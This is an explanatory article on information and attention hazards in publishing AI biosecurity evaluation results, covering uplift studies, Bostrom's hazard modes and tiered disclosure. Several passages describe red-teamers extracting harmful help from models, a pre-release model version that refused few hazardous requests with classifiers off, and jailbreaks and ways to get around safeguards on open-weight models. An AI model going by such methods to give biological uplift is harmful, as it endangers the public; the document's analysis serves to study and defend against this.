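# Information hazards and attention hazards in publishing AI biosecurity evaluation results

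## How AI models are tested for biological misuse, and who reads the results

A biosecurity evaluation tests whether an AI model has knowledge or abilities that could help someone cause biological harm. AI companies run these tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually before releasing a new one. Government institutes and independent specialists also run them. The results help a company decide how much protection a model needs, and several leading companies regularly publish part of them. A published report can give attackers useful details or alert them to a possibility they had overlooked. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for risks that arise from spreading true information. When the danger comes from drawing attention to something, specialists call it an "attention hazard".

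The tests address the concern that AI could substitute for scientific training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review prepared with help from more than 100 experts, describes models that explain published science, draft laboratory protocols and find faults in experiments. Medical researchers want these abilities, but they could also help someone without the expertise to make a biological weapon do so. How much they would help is uncertain, because that person would still have to obtain equipment and controlled materials and do difficult work by hand.

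### Threat models, thresholds and safeguards

Evaluators start from a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, by what steps and with what resources. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting these tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a small group with modest funds and at most an undergraduate science degree. Specialised laboratory technique is a major obstacle for such a group, so a model that gave it expert advice in plain language would be worrying. A state programme that already employs experts would gain much less from the same advice, so a test built around beginners is a poor guide to how much a model would help it.

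Many developers have also set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that sets its threshold at a model that enables "an individual with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon. OpenAI calls its corresponding level "High", and Anthropic ties its thresholds to numbered AI Safety Levels.

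A company may treat a model as having crossed a threshold without showing that it has. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 at AI Safety Level 3 in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, the company's tests had found no definitive evidence of the relevant abilities, but it could not rule out that further tests would find them. OpenAI gave a similar reason for treating GPT-5 Thinking as High. Its wording was firmer in November 2026, when it said it had "determined" that both of its new models meet the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi. Readers of a company's report therefore have to check whether "High" means that the company determined the model meets the threshold or only that it could not rule this out.

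The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses "safeguards" to mean measures to prevent the misuse of a model (*Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations*, 2025). Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add separate filters, called classifiers, that check what users ask and what the model answers.

### Three kinds of test, on one harmless task

The Frontier Model Forum's December 2024 taxonomy of biological evaluations distinguishes benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies, usually called uplift studies. An ordinary laboratory task can show how they differ. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) at Los Alamos National Laboratory asked beginners to put a piece of DNA into harmless bacteria so that the bacteria would produce proinsulin, which the body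 converts into insulin.

This is a proxy task, a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one because it needs similar skills. One reason to use a proxy is safety, since an untrained volunteer will make mistakes and no likely mistake should create a hazard. Another reason is legal risk. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers who study AI assistance with real weapons work, or publish such a study, may inadvertently violate national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention.

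A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which evaluators score models. For the proinsulin task, evaluators might describe an experiment in which the bacteria grew but made no proinsulin, and ask the model for the most likely cause. Software can put hundreds of such questions to every new model and compare the scores. The scores measure how well a model troubleshoots on paper, but not whether a beginner would think to ask the question, understand the answer or have the manual skill to act on it.

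A low score on a biology test often carries more information than a high one. McCaslin and colleagues imagine a multiple-choice test on which novices score 60%. Because answering the questions is easier than helping with real laboratory work, a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level ability. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model has that ability, and calls for more testing. Current models largely score too high to be ruled out this way. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that OpenAI's new model scored about 61% on a test of practical virology knowledge for which the expert baseline is 21.6%. That score can't rule out expert-level ability, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the model is either. Turner's review, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), examines this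 gap between test scores and danger.

Some newer tests have the model carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) includes a passage from OpenAI describing one such test, in which an outside firm, Sequitur Research, had the model run a simulation of a weeks-long laboratory project on harmless organisms. OpenAI added that it does not yet have a threshold for a concerning result.

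In red-teaming, experts deliberately try to obtain harmful help from a model, adapting each request to the model's last answer. If a developer had trained a model to withhold the proinsulin procedure, for example, red-teamers would try to extract working instructions and record how far they got and how much effort it took. This can expose weaknesses that a fixed list of questions would miss, but it is a poor measure of how much the model adds. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and the reports rarely compare it with what a motivated person could find through an ordinary web search. Without that comparison, the proinsulin exercise could not support an alarming conclusion, since the Los Alamos volunteers without AI could look up scholarly papers, suppliers' protocols and blogs. The outcome also depends heavily on the red team's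 members and resources, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out. A novice might act on a wrong answer that an expert would recognise and follow up with another request.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with a baseline such as internet search alone, and an uplift study measures it by experiment. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten laboratory employees who had never done this kind of bench work and randomly chose five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, while the rest used only the internet. Everyone had the same equipment, about three days, and a second attempt if the first failed. A chemical analysis at the end tested for proinsulin. Watching people work also revealed problems that a set of questions would have missed. In an earlier trial with a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice, the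 chatbot repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none.

The study has limits that are hard to avoid with its design. Four of the five ChatGPT users and three of the five people in the internet group completed all the steps within two attempts, a difference too small to show that ChatGPT helped. The task was easy enough for the internet group that there was little room for improvement, and an expert helped volunteers who were stuck. A bigger study would cost more and take longer. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that uplift studies take weeks to months and consider them impractical for every new model, while *BioTIER* (2026), which presents its own benchmark, also cites ethical constraints. The model tested may be obsolete by the time a study is published. The results also concern proinsulin, so applying them to weapons depends on the threat model and on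 the judgement that the skills are similar.

Evaluators also test a model's safeguards separately from its abilities. BioTIER has 542 prompts, some hazardous and some benign, because a model that refused every biology question would be safe but not useful. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, so results from launch day may soon be out of date. Tests of ability often use a version of the model without its safeguards. The virology score of 61% came from a version with its classifiers off, and SecureBio excluded refused questions from the calculation. The score therefore measures what the model knows, which may be more than an ordinary user can get from it.

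### From the test to the public

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra, the model in SecureBio's report, on October 26, 2026, and received preliminary findings four days later. In one serious finding, an early version of the model with the classifiers off refused only 2.1% of the requests in one hazardous category, where earlier models had refused them all. Versions with full safeguards still blocked every request. OpenAI supplied a corrected version, which refused every request even without the classifiers. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and the model was released on November 17. The public learned of the weakness after OpenAI had repaired it, when SecureBio published a summary and its full technical report on December 2.

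Some findings are never shared beyond the first stage. For the same model, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for sensitive information about biological threats in a version without safeguards. The experts worked in a secure setting and shared no details outside the testing group. OpenAI published their overall verdict that the model was weak at open-ended ideas of this kind. In the passage that Turner reproduces, it explained that specific findings could draw attention to harmful insights.

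A government may see results before the public does. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the US government its plans and the model's capabilities. At the government's request, OpenAI began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners.

The main public document is the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day it released the model, with separate parts on the tests for each biological threshold, on threat models and on safeguards. University and government researchers more often publish a paper, as the Los Alamos group did, and don't need to wait for a product launch. Anyone who decides what to make public, whether an evaluator, a company or a news outlet, can be called a reporter.

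Journalists and bloggers then pass the results on, usually in shorter form. Turner's post appeared four days after the system card. *Silicon meets DNA*, a November 2026 feature in the Hindustan Times, quoted a paper on novice uplift that had come out in February. Homeland Security Newswire, a news service, listed a new analysis of an older uplift study two weeks after the analysis came out. Its one-sentence summary said that the AI models of 2025 had often given participants wrong advice, but left out the chart that opens the analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which shows the accuracy of AI advice rising by 2026.

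### Who reads the results

A model's developer, who can repair a safeguard or delay a release, has the most direct use for a result. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, expect other developers to revise their own safety frameworks, emergency plans and customer screening when they hear of a new capability elsewhere.

Governments can respond to evaluation results in ways that no company can. Kolt and colleagues suggest that national security experts who receive a report of a new biological capability could propose further tests or new rules. Early notice also gives a country time to build defences. To do these things, officials need technical detail and the means to keep it secret.

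Other evaluators want to know how a test worked so they can check it, repeat it or build a better one. Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, went back to the transcripts of another group's participants to find out why AI had not helped them more, which the final scores could not have shown.

The public includes customers, voters, journalists and scientists in other fields. Few of them will rerun a test, but they can ask whether a company's evidence supports its claim that a model is safe to release. For example, thezvi went through the GPT-6.2 card part by part and doubted, without much confidence, that the models deserved OpenAI's highest biological rating.

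Potential attackers can read these reports too. Depending on what a report includes, they might learn which model is most capable, where its safeguards were weak, which kinds of work it makes easier, or simply that experts take a certain danger seriously. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* acknowledges that reports may increase the risks they are meant to clarify, and proposes that some information go only to trusted experts or stay private.

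Before publication, evaluators and developers can choose who receives their results. SecureBio could tell OpenAI about a weak safeguard while hardly anyone else knew of it, and OpenAI could brief only the US government. A system card or paper on the open web gives every reader the same text. If it includes an example question to help other evaluators judge how hard a test was, attackers can read the question too, and redacting it would also hide it from the evaluators.

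## The difference between an information hazard and an attention hazard

The vocabulary for these risks comes from a philosophy paper, *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011). Bostrom counts even the prospect that true information will spread as a risk, if the information "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". An alarming test result in a company's private files is therefore already an information hazard, because someone could leak or steal it. He set aside false information because many of the ways it does harm are obvious.

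Some writers use "information hazard" for the information itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes information hazards as "information that may be harmful to share", and *Information Hazards*, a wiki entry by Bloom and Alex_Altair on the AI Alignment Forum, uses the term in much the same way. The distinction between the information and its risk hardly matters in conversation, but it matters to someone reporting evaluation results, because the risk depends on who reads them. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) points out that the same biological information can be hazardous if a rogue state has it and harmless if a would-be terrorist does, because the two differ in money, equipment and skill.

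### Bostrom's six modes

Bostrom sorted information hazards by how the information reaches people, and named six "modes". Recent work on AI evaluations has examples of all six.

In a data hazard, specific data create the risk. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. In an evaluation, the most likely source of such data is the test material, since a question that checks for dangerous knowledge may contain some. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, has 107 evaluations. Two paired examples are on the open web, but access to the full set is restricted, which the accompanying paper describes as accepted practice in biosecurity research.

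In an idea hazard, a general idea creates a risk even without details. Bostrom adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make it more likely that someone else will manage it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) provide such a demonstration in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, and compared results from using several AI models with results from using the internet alone. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. An attacker who had assumed that such problems require years of training could learn otherwise from this result, without seeing any of the questions.

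An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to ideas or data raises the risk, even if they are already known. Bostrom reasons that an attacker has countless methods to search through, and that attention to a few of them shortens the search. When Zhang and colleagues review earlier research, they repeat findings that were already public. They also single out two kinds of laboratory work in which models do particularly well and where help could remove an obstacle for a beginner.

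A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy. Bostrom's examples include a firm's way of organising itself and a bad role model. Zhang and colleagues catalogued 28 kinds of behaviour among their participants and examined which were associated with better results. A reader could imitate the successful participants' habits without learning any biology from the paper.

A signaling hazard comes from what an action reveals about whoever takes it. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety designation partly because of its own uplift trials. Someone who never saw the trial data could infer from this decision that Anthropic took the results seriously, and conclude that the model was worth trying.

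An evocation hazard comes from the way a writer presents something, since a vivid account can stir a reader when a dry one would not. Zhang and colleagues write that AI often raised novices to "expert or super-expert levels". On one of the tests where the novices outscored the experts, the novices scored about 41% and the experts 31%. The quoted phrase is more likely than the percentages to excite someone with bad intentions.

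Bostrom thought that people were especially likely to overlook attention, template, signaling and evocation hazards. Evaluation reports support his view. An editor who checks a draft for dangerous facts will probably catch a hazardous test question, but has no reason to flag the word "super-expert" or a summary of published research.

Bostrom also sorted hazards by the harm they do, under more than twenty further headings. An enemy hazard arises when information makes an adversary stronger, and an intellectual property hazard arises when a rival firm might obtain a company's secrets. The leak of a private set of test questions could be both. The Frontier Model Forum's reasons for keeping certain training data private include both misuse risks and proprietary concerns. A company that withholds something as an "information hazard" in Bostrom's broad sense may therefore be protecting the public,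 its business or both.

Most people don't need so many categories, and simpler typologies have appeared since. One sorts most hazards into three groups. Capability hazards give someone new or better means of doing harm. Direct hazards hurt the person who learns the information, as bad news can. Mindset hazards are true facts that interact with a person's beliefs or biases and motivate bad actions. Most biosecurity worries are about capability. The scheme is easy to remember, but it has no separate category for attention hazards. Coverage of a well-known method, for example, might give one reader a capability and another a motive.

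### What "information and attention hazards" means

Bostrom classes attention hazards as a kind of information hazard, which makes the phrase "information and attention hazards" redundant in his terms. The Frontier Model Forum uses the phrase throughout its March 2025 brief on reporting evaluations without defining either term, but its recommendations make the intended contrast fairly clear. The Forum advises evaluators to publish a sample question but redact the specific virus, to avoid giving readers useful content. It also advises them not to draw undue attention to an especially vulnerable model, out of concern for what readers will notice.

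In this usage, "information hazard" is narrower and covers roughly what Bostrom called data hazards and idea hazards. The Forum doesn't consistently distinguish information hazards from attention hazards. It explains in general terms that reporting could increase risk by raising awareness of how people might misuse AI, which describes an attention hazard and doesn't mention useful content. Writers who mean the hazard from content can avoid the ambiguity by writing "data hazard" or "idea hazard".

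### A test: what if every fact were already public?

To separate the risk due to content from the risk due to attention, we can ask whether releasing a report would still raise the risk if every fact in it were already public. Any risk that would remain is an attention hazard. The rest comes from the content and is a data or idea hazard.

Two of the benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used were already public, and a few participants found some of the questions in full online. Reprinting one of those questions would give an attacker no new content. Other benchmarks in the study were proprietary, and printing a hazardous question from one of them could create a data hazard unless someone had already posted the same question elsewhere. The facts in the team's review of earlier research were already public, but singling out two kinds of work could still help someone choose between them.

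Outsiders can't always apply the test. OpenAI withheld the specific findings of its two pandemic experts because publishing them could draw attention to harmful insights. The risk was an attention hazard if those insights were already in the scientific literature, and an idea hazard as well if the model had produced something new. Outsiders can't tell which from the overall verdict that OpenAI published.

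A fact can be public and still sit on an obscure web page where a given attacker will never find it. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* leaves out the citations for one of its own paragraphs for this reason. A single link to a dangerous detail that is already public may seem nearly harmless, but many links make the detail easy for anyone to find. By the test this is an attention hazard, since no link reveals a secret, but enough links may help an attacker about as much as publishing the detail for the first time would.

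Lewis and colleagues add that the answer depends on who the attackers are. A few sophisticated attackers probably know an easily discovered fact already, or will soon work it out. Publicising the same fact can be risky if the concern is a large number of unsophisticated attackers, because many of them would never have found it alone. The test therefore works best when it is applied to a particular threat model and "already public" is taken to mean "already within this attacker's reach".

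### Findings that are hard to classify

Zhang and colleagues describe their result as a potential "barrier-lowering" attention hazard, because it shows that people with little training can perform at expert level with AI. "Idea hazard" fits Bostrom's definitions better, because the paper shows that something is possible. But the result was also news, which draws attention. If the finding were already public, only the risk from drawing attention to it would remain.

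How much would disappear depends on what readers already knew. An earlier benchmark study had found that a leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on practical questions, so people who followed the field already knew that models contained this knowledge. Zhang and colleagues added evidence that novices could extract it. A second study with the same result, or a newspaper article about Zhang and colleagues' study, would add less to the idea hazard but could still attract plenty of attention.

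Zhang and colleagues left out operational detail and published aggregated results. This is a sensible precaution against data hazards, but it can't remove an idea hazard when the main finding is the idea. Publishing the finding therefore needed a separate justification, and they argued that concealing it would hold back oversight and safeguards.

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so a claim that exaggerates how much AI helps novices is not an information hazard in his sense, however many attackers it attracts. Such exaggeration can be slight and unintended. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it, but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly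 three and a half times as high. The odds ratio is larger because odds compare right answers with wrong ones, and these went from about 5 right for every 95 wrong to about 17 for every 83.

The abstract also states that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. In the results section, the same percentage refers to participants who gave "no indication of difficulty", which could include people who didn't comment on difficulty at all.

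Calling exaggerated claims information hazards would suggest the wrong remedy. A reporter may have to choose between publishing and withholding a true finding, but can correct an exaggerated one. The correction helps honest readers and makes the report less attractive to attackers.

Sometimes nobody can tell at the time of publication how hazardous a finding is. Lewis and colleagues recount a case from 2013, when researchers announced a new type of bacterial toxin and reported that existing antidotes did not neutralise it. Fearing misuse, they obtained permission to publish without the toxin's genetic sequence. Other laboratories later examined the bacteria and found that the toxin was less different from known types than reported and that existing antidotes did work against it. The researchers had published a false and alarming claim about antidotes while withholding the sequence, which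 was true information and a data hazard, though probably a smaller one than they had feared.

### Why calling something a hazard does not settle whether to publish it

An information hazard is a risk of harm, so publishing a paper can be an information hazard even if no harm results. A guide to the term written for Convergence Analysis, a research group, gives the example of a paper on a technology that looks dangerous but turns out to be safe. When there is no specific reason to expect harm, the guide recommends the weaker phrase "potential information hazard", and it advises against calling all biological research an information hazard. Likewise, an AI evaluation isn't hazardous merely because it concerns biology. To call the Los Alamos proinsulin study an information hazard, for example, a critic would have to explain how its results might lead to harm.

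Even a well-founded hazard label does not settle whether to publish. Bostrom wrote that his categories do not by themselves determine what to do in any particular case, and that the best response is often to proceed as if the hazard did not exist, because the benefits of information can far outweigh its harms. Lewis and colleagues also treat misuse as only one consideration. To weigh a hazard against other considerations, a reporter needs at least a rough idea of its size.

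### Attempts and chances of success

One way to think about size is to split the risk into two factors:

expected successful attacks = attempts × chance of success per attempt

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses these factors, together with the harm each successful attack would do, to estimate how much harm AI adds. For each type of attack, it subtracts the harm that would happen without AI from the harm with AI, then adds up the differences. The method is meant for setting capability thresholds, but the same subtraction works for publication. The risk a report creates is the total harm with the report minus the total without it.

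Data and idea hazards mostly raise the chance of success, because they give attackers useful information. Attention mostly raises the number of attempts, because more people think of an attack or decide one is worth trying. It can also raise the chance of success if it steers attackers from a poor method to a better one. The numbers in this table are invented and show only how the arithmetic works.

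| Invented case | Attempts per year | Chance of success per attempt | Expected successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 2 | 0.5% | 0.010 |
| Report doubles the attempts | 4 | 0.5% | 0.020 |
| Report improves the chance of success | 2 | 0.6% | 0.012 |
| Report does both | 4 | 0.6% | 0.024 |

A value of 0.010 means one successful attack per century on average. Extra attempts alone add 0.010 and a better chance of success alone adds 0.002, but together they add 0.014. This is more than the 0.012 from adding the two separate increases because the additional attackers also use the better information.

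Attention looks more dangerous than content here only because, in this example, attention doubles the number of attempts while content raises the chance of success by a fifth. If attention instead raised attempts by a fifth, to 2.4 a year, the result would be 0.012, and if content doubled the chance of success to 1%, it would be 0.020. Real figures are lacking, and Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence on biological risk is too thin to support a numerical threshold. For now, the formula is more useful for identifying which factor a passage would change than for producing an estimate.

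The chance of success can be broken into steps. In their model of cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of getting through each necessary stage. In our invented example, an attacker with a 10% chance of overcoming one obstacle and then a 5% chance of overcoming the next has a 0.5% chance overall. A report that raises the first chance to 12% raises the overall chance to the 0.6% in the table. If this attacker could not overcome the second obstacle, help with the first would make no difference. Lewis and colleagues make a similar point by comparing information to the pieces of a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when more of the others are still missing, and the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous.

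Attackers also differ in capability. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modeled whether the many people with few resources or the few powerful actors pose the greater biological risk. The same question applies to the people a report attracts. If the two extra attackers in the table were beginners with a 0.1% chance each, the total would be 0.012 instead of 0.020.

An exaggerated claim could even reduce the expected number of successes for a while. If one of the original two attackers gives up a method with a 0.5% chance of success for an overpraised one with a 0.1% chance, the expected number falls from 0.010 to 0.006. But the same claim might bring in new people, and four beginners with a 0.1% chance each would cancel the reduction.

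## What each part of a report could give away, and who should see it

An evaluation report can contain both a harmless description of its volunteers and a set of questions that nobody should post online, so it makes sense to decide what to publish one part at a time. The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 guide to reporting, which draws on discussions with experts, assigns 18 kinds of information to three tiers. Tier 1 is open to the public. Tier 2 is for trusted networks, which include government agencies, trusted researchers and other AI developers. Tier 3 is for the few parties responsible for safeguarding the model, mainly its developer. Giving different audiences different amounts of detail is called tiered disclosure.

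The Forum wants information to reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this won't create a hazard. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's department for innovation and science (ISED), names almost the same three audiences but defaults to being as transparent as possible. Both would publish the purpose of a test and withhold a dataset of hazardous questions. The difference matters for the parts in between, such as a detailed analysis, which ISED's approach would publish unless there was a reason not to.

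### Describing the test

Honest readers need to know the research question to understand what a result can show. For example, a test of whether a model helps beginners find faults in an experiment can't show whether it helps experts design one. An attacker learns almost nothing from a question worded this generally. More precise questions are riskier, because naming the exact step that evaluators consider hardest reveals part of their threat model. The Forum therefore wants evaluators to publish the research question only to the extent that it reveals nothing hazardous about the threat model. A report can normally name a branch of biology, such as virology, but evaluators may prefer to omit it if the results are worrying.

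A short account of the method lets readers judge how much weight a result deserves, but other evaluators need far more detail to repeat the study. The full methods of an uplift study could include tasks and instructions that would teach a beginner the skills under test. The Forum puts in-depth methods in Tier 2 and recommends sharing those of uplift studies no further than trusted networks. It makes an exception for public benchmarks, whose methods it asks evaluators to report in full.

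Readers also need to know who took part, since the same score means different things for beginners and for trained biologists. But if complete beginners succeeded at something difficult, other beginners could learn from the description that they might succeed too. In Bostrom's terms, this is mainly an idea hazard. The Forum allows evaluators to describe participants more vaguely after some results, to reduce what it calls attention hazards.

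An example task shows how hard a test was and what kind of help it measured. The Forum would publish harmless examples, with a note saying they are low-risk, and restrict hazardous ones to Tier 2 or 3. ISED also mentions the option of writing synthetic examples that resemble the real questions but contain nothing sensitive. A question shows what experts think is worth asking, but the correct answer is usually more hazardous because it may solve a practical problem. SecureBio doesn't give companies the solutions to the private tests it runs on their models. It lists this as a way to protect the integrity of its tests, but withholding the solutions also limits how many people see the most hazardous part of a test.

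Fixing the model doesn't remove any of these hazards. A hazardous answer is still correct, and readers still know which step worries the experts.

### Naming models and reporting scores

Other researchers can't repeat a test or connect its result to a product unless they know which model the evaluators used. But an attacker could use a list of models with their results to choose a model. The Forum recommends naming a model if the results offer no insight that could significantly increase biological risk. It also recommends naming a model that is already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help with the problem. But it advises against naming a model with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase the risk. The last two recommendations conflict when a publicly available model has such a weakness, which is when the decision matters most. A reporter could reconcile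 them by naming the model at once and withholding the weakness until the developer has fixed it.

Reports may now need to name more than the model tested. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) concerns AI agents, which can plan and carry out long tasks, and specialised biological software. Used together, they may have abilities that tests of either one alone would miss. A report on a combined test has to identify the software for its result to make sense, but a ranking of the best combinations would save an attacker some searching. The 2025 tiers have no entry for this information.

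Most readers mainly want the headline scores. The Forum would publish a model's accuracy, the human baseline and a general level of risk before and after safeguards. A high score can be an idea hazard, and an attacker can also learn from a large difference between the two risk levels how much the safeguards are blocking. Stronger safeguards can make the model harder to misuse, but readers will still know that a model of this kind has the ability.

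Scores can also lead both attackers and honest readers to conclude wrongly that one model is better than another. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of scores to expect on similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model that scores 87 may be no more capable. Publishing the intervals does not reduce security and makes an unjustified ranking less likely.

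A detailed analysis breaks a result down by type of task. Developers can use it to strengthen the right safeguards, and other evaluators can use it to design better tests. An attacker could use it to find the tasks the model helps with most. The Forum puts this analysis in Tier 2 but would publish the calculation behind a score, unless the calculation reveals abilities relevant to misuse. SecureBio gives its results as overall summary statistics so that developers can't work out which tasks to train for. This also prevents attackers from using the results to work out which tasks the model does best.

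The study's limitations belong in Tier 1. They rarely help an attacker, and stating clearly that a study was small or used an easy task makes people less likely to exaggerate its findings.

### Threat models, weaknesses and datasets

An outside expert needs a fully specified threat model to tell whether a test covers a real obstacle. But an attacker could use that threat model as a plan that specialists have already checked for plausibility. The Forum puts full threat models in Tier 2 and recommends keeping those for the most severe threats mostly private. The public can still have an outline, such as McCaslin and colleagues' example of a small group with modest funds. A threat model describes people and laboratories as much as AI, so most of it remains valid after a developer fixes an AI model.

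Specific weaknesses, such as a way to make a particular model produce hazardous information, are in Tier 3. The developer needs the exact details to fix them. Customers and voters mainly need to know that a weakness existed, how serious it was and whether the developer has fixed it.

Weaknesses are also the part of a report most likely to become less dangerous over time. The Forum proposes sharing them more widely after a repair or after a set period, such as 12 months. Publishing after a repair lets other developers learn from the problem once the method no longer works on the original model. The method may still work on a competitor's model, which is a good reason to warn other developers before publishing.

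A time limit prevents a company from keeping a weakness secret forever by never repairing it. But if the weakness is still there after 12 months, publishing the details would give attackers a working method. Elsewhere in the same guide, the Forum advises against publishing findings that point to an exploitable weakness until someone has fixed it. The two statements are compatible if "more widely" means sharing with trusted networks while the weakness remains, and with the public only after the repair.

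Neither rule works well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Forum's July 2026 brief notes that people could modify such models or combine them with other tools in ways that get around safeguards. A developer can release a repaired version but can't recall the copies people already have, so a weakness may be as useful to an attacker after a year as on the first day.

Datasets are in Tier 3 too. The training data that made a model better at a biology benchmark could help someone improve another model in the same way. Developers may still want to announce what data they left out, and the Forum gives the exclusion of virology data as an example. The questions in a private test can be hazardous in themselves, but even harmless ones may need protection. If they appear online, developers may train new models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test then measures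 memory instead of ability. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends keeping questions or answers private for this reason.

ISED suggests that evaluators describe how they built and checked a dataset instead of releasing it. An outsider can then assess how carefully a test was made, but not whether a particular question was wrong. Someone has to inspect the questions to find such errors, and the Forum allows that sharing private test sets with other evaluators through trusted networks can be worthwhile.

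### The trusted network since 2025

The Frontier Model Forum doesn't appear to have revised its tiers. Its *Publications* page, which has entries up to July 31, 2026, lists only the version of March 18, 2025. But the arrangements for sharing have changed. Ten days after that version came out, the Forum announced that its member companies had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

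According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), the companies in the pilot are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members had already exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. It gives no figures for how much they shared.

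The 2025 guide treated specific weaknesses as too sensitive even for trusted networks, unless a recipient needed them to make a decision. Competing developers now exchange some of them, but their network is narrower than the one the guide describes because it doesn't yet include governments, academics or independent evaluators. The Forum plans to bring in more AI companies and explore sharing with governments. For now, information shared only through this network reaches six companies and nobody whose job is to check their claims, so a developer that wants outside scrutiny has to arrange it separately.

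### The disagreement over model enhancements

Evaluators often try to maximise a model's performance before they test it. They may refine their instructions, train the model further on specialised examples (fine-tuning), or add software that lets it use tools and work in stages (scaffolding). The Frontier Model Forum calls these methods model enhancements, and many evaluators call the process capability elicitation.

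A score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how the model was prompted and which tools it had. Suppose a model answers 30% of a set of questions correctly with plain instructions and 60% with a search tool. A reader who sees only the 30% could conclude that the model lacks an ability that a determined user could bring out in an afternoon. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluators who choose prompts and tools badly may seriously misjudge a model. It wants evaluators who refine a test in stages to record each change, their reason for it and its effect on the result. But its guidance is for automated tests in general and doesn't weigh the hazards of publishing such a record for biology.

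The Forum put model enhancements in Tier 2 because its experts did not agree enough to move them to Tier 1. Many wanted full publication so that others could interpret and reproduce the results. The argument against publication is that a malicious reader could use the information to get more out of a model, and might notice a dangerous ability they would otherwise have missed.

The Forum suggests a compromise in which reports give the hours that evaluators spent on enhancements, or a general principle such as the use of tools, but leave out the details. The case for publishing the hours is much stronger after a low score than after a high one. A low score is more credible if readers know that evaluators spent forty hours on enhancements, although the hours don't show how skilled the evaluators were. But if the model scored well after only two hours, an attacker would learn that the ability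 is easy to reach.

### When the result decides how much to publish

The Forum applies the same reasoning to much of a report. It marks eight of its 18 items as results-dependent, meaning their tier can change with the outcome, and its footnotes treat the branch of biology and the description of participants the same way. Some of the experts it consulted want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. An attacker has less to exploit in that case, and outsiders need the evidence to check the claim. But if a model has crossed a capability threshold, researchers may choose to publish little more than an overall level of risk.

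Even when a model fails every question, publishing the scores and methods is safer than publishing the questions. Next year's model may be able to answer them, and a company can't take back a test that it has published.

If companies publish details only after reassuring results, every reader can infer from a report without details that the result was bad. The Forum doesn't discuss this problem. The table uses invented numbers to show how strong this signal would be if 20 of every 100 models tested crossed a threshold.

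| When companies leave out the details | Reports without details | Chance that such a model crossed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Only after bad results | 20 | 100% |
| After all bad results and a tenth of good ones | 28 | 71% |
| After all bad results and half of good ones | 60 | 33% |
| Always | 100 | 20% |

In the first row, readers learn as much from missing details as they would from an announcement. In the second, companies also leave details out of eight reassuring reports, perhaps to protect trade secrets, so readers are less sure what missing details mean. In the last row, readers learn nothing from missing details, because they would have guessed 20% before opening the report.

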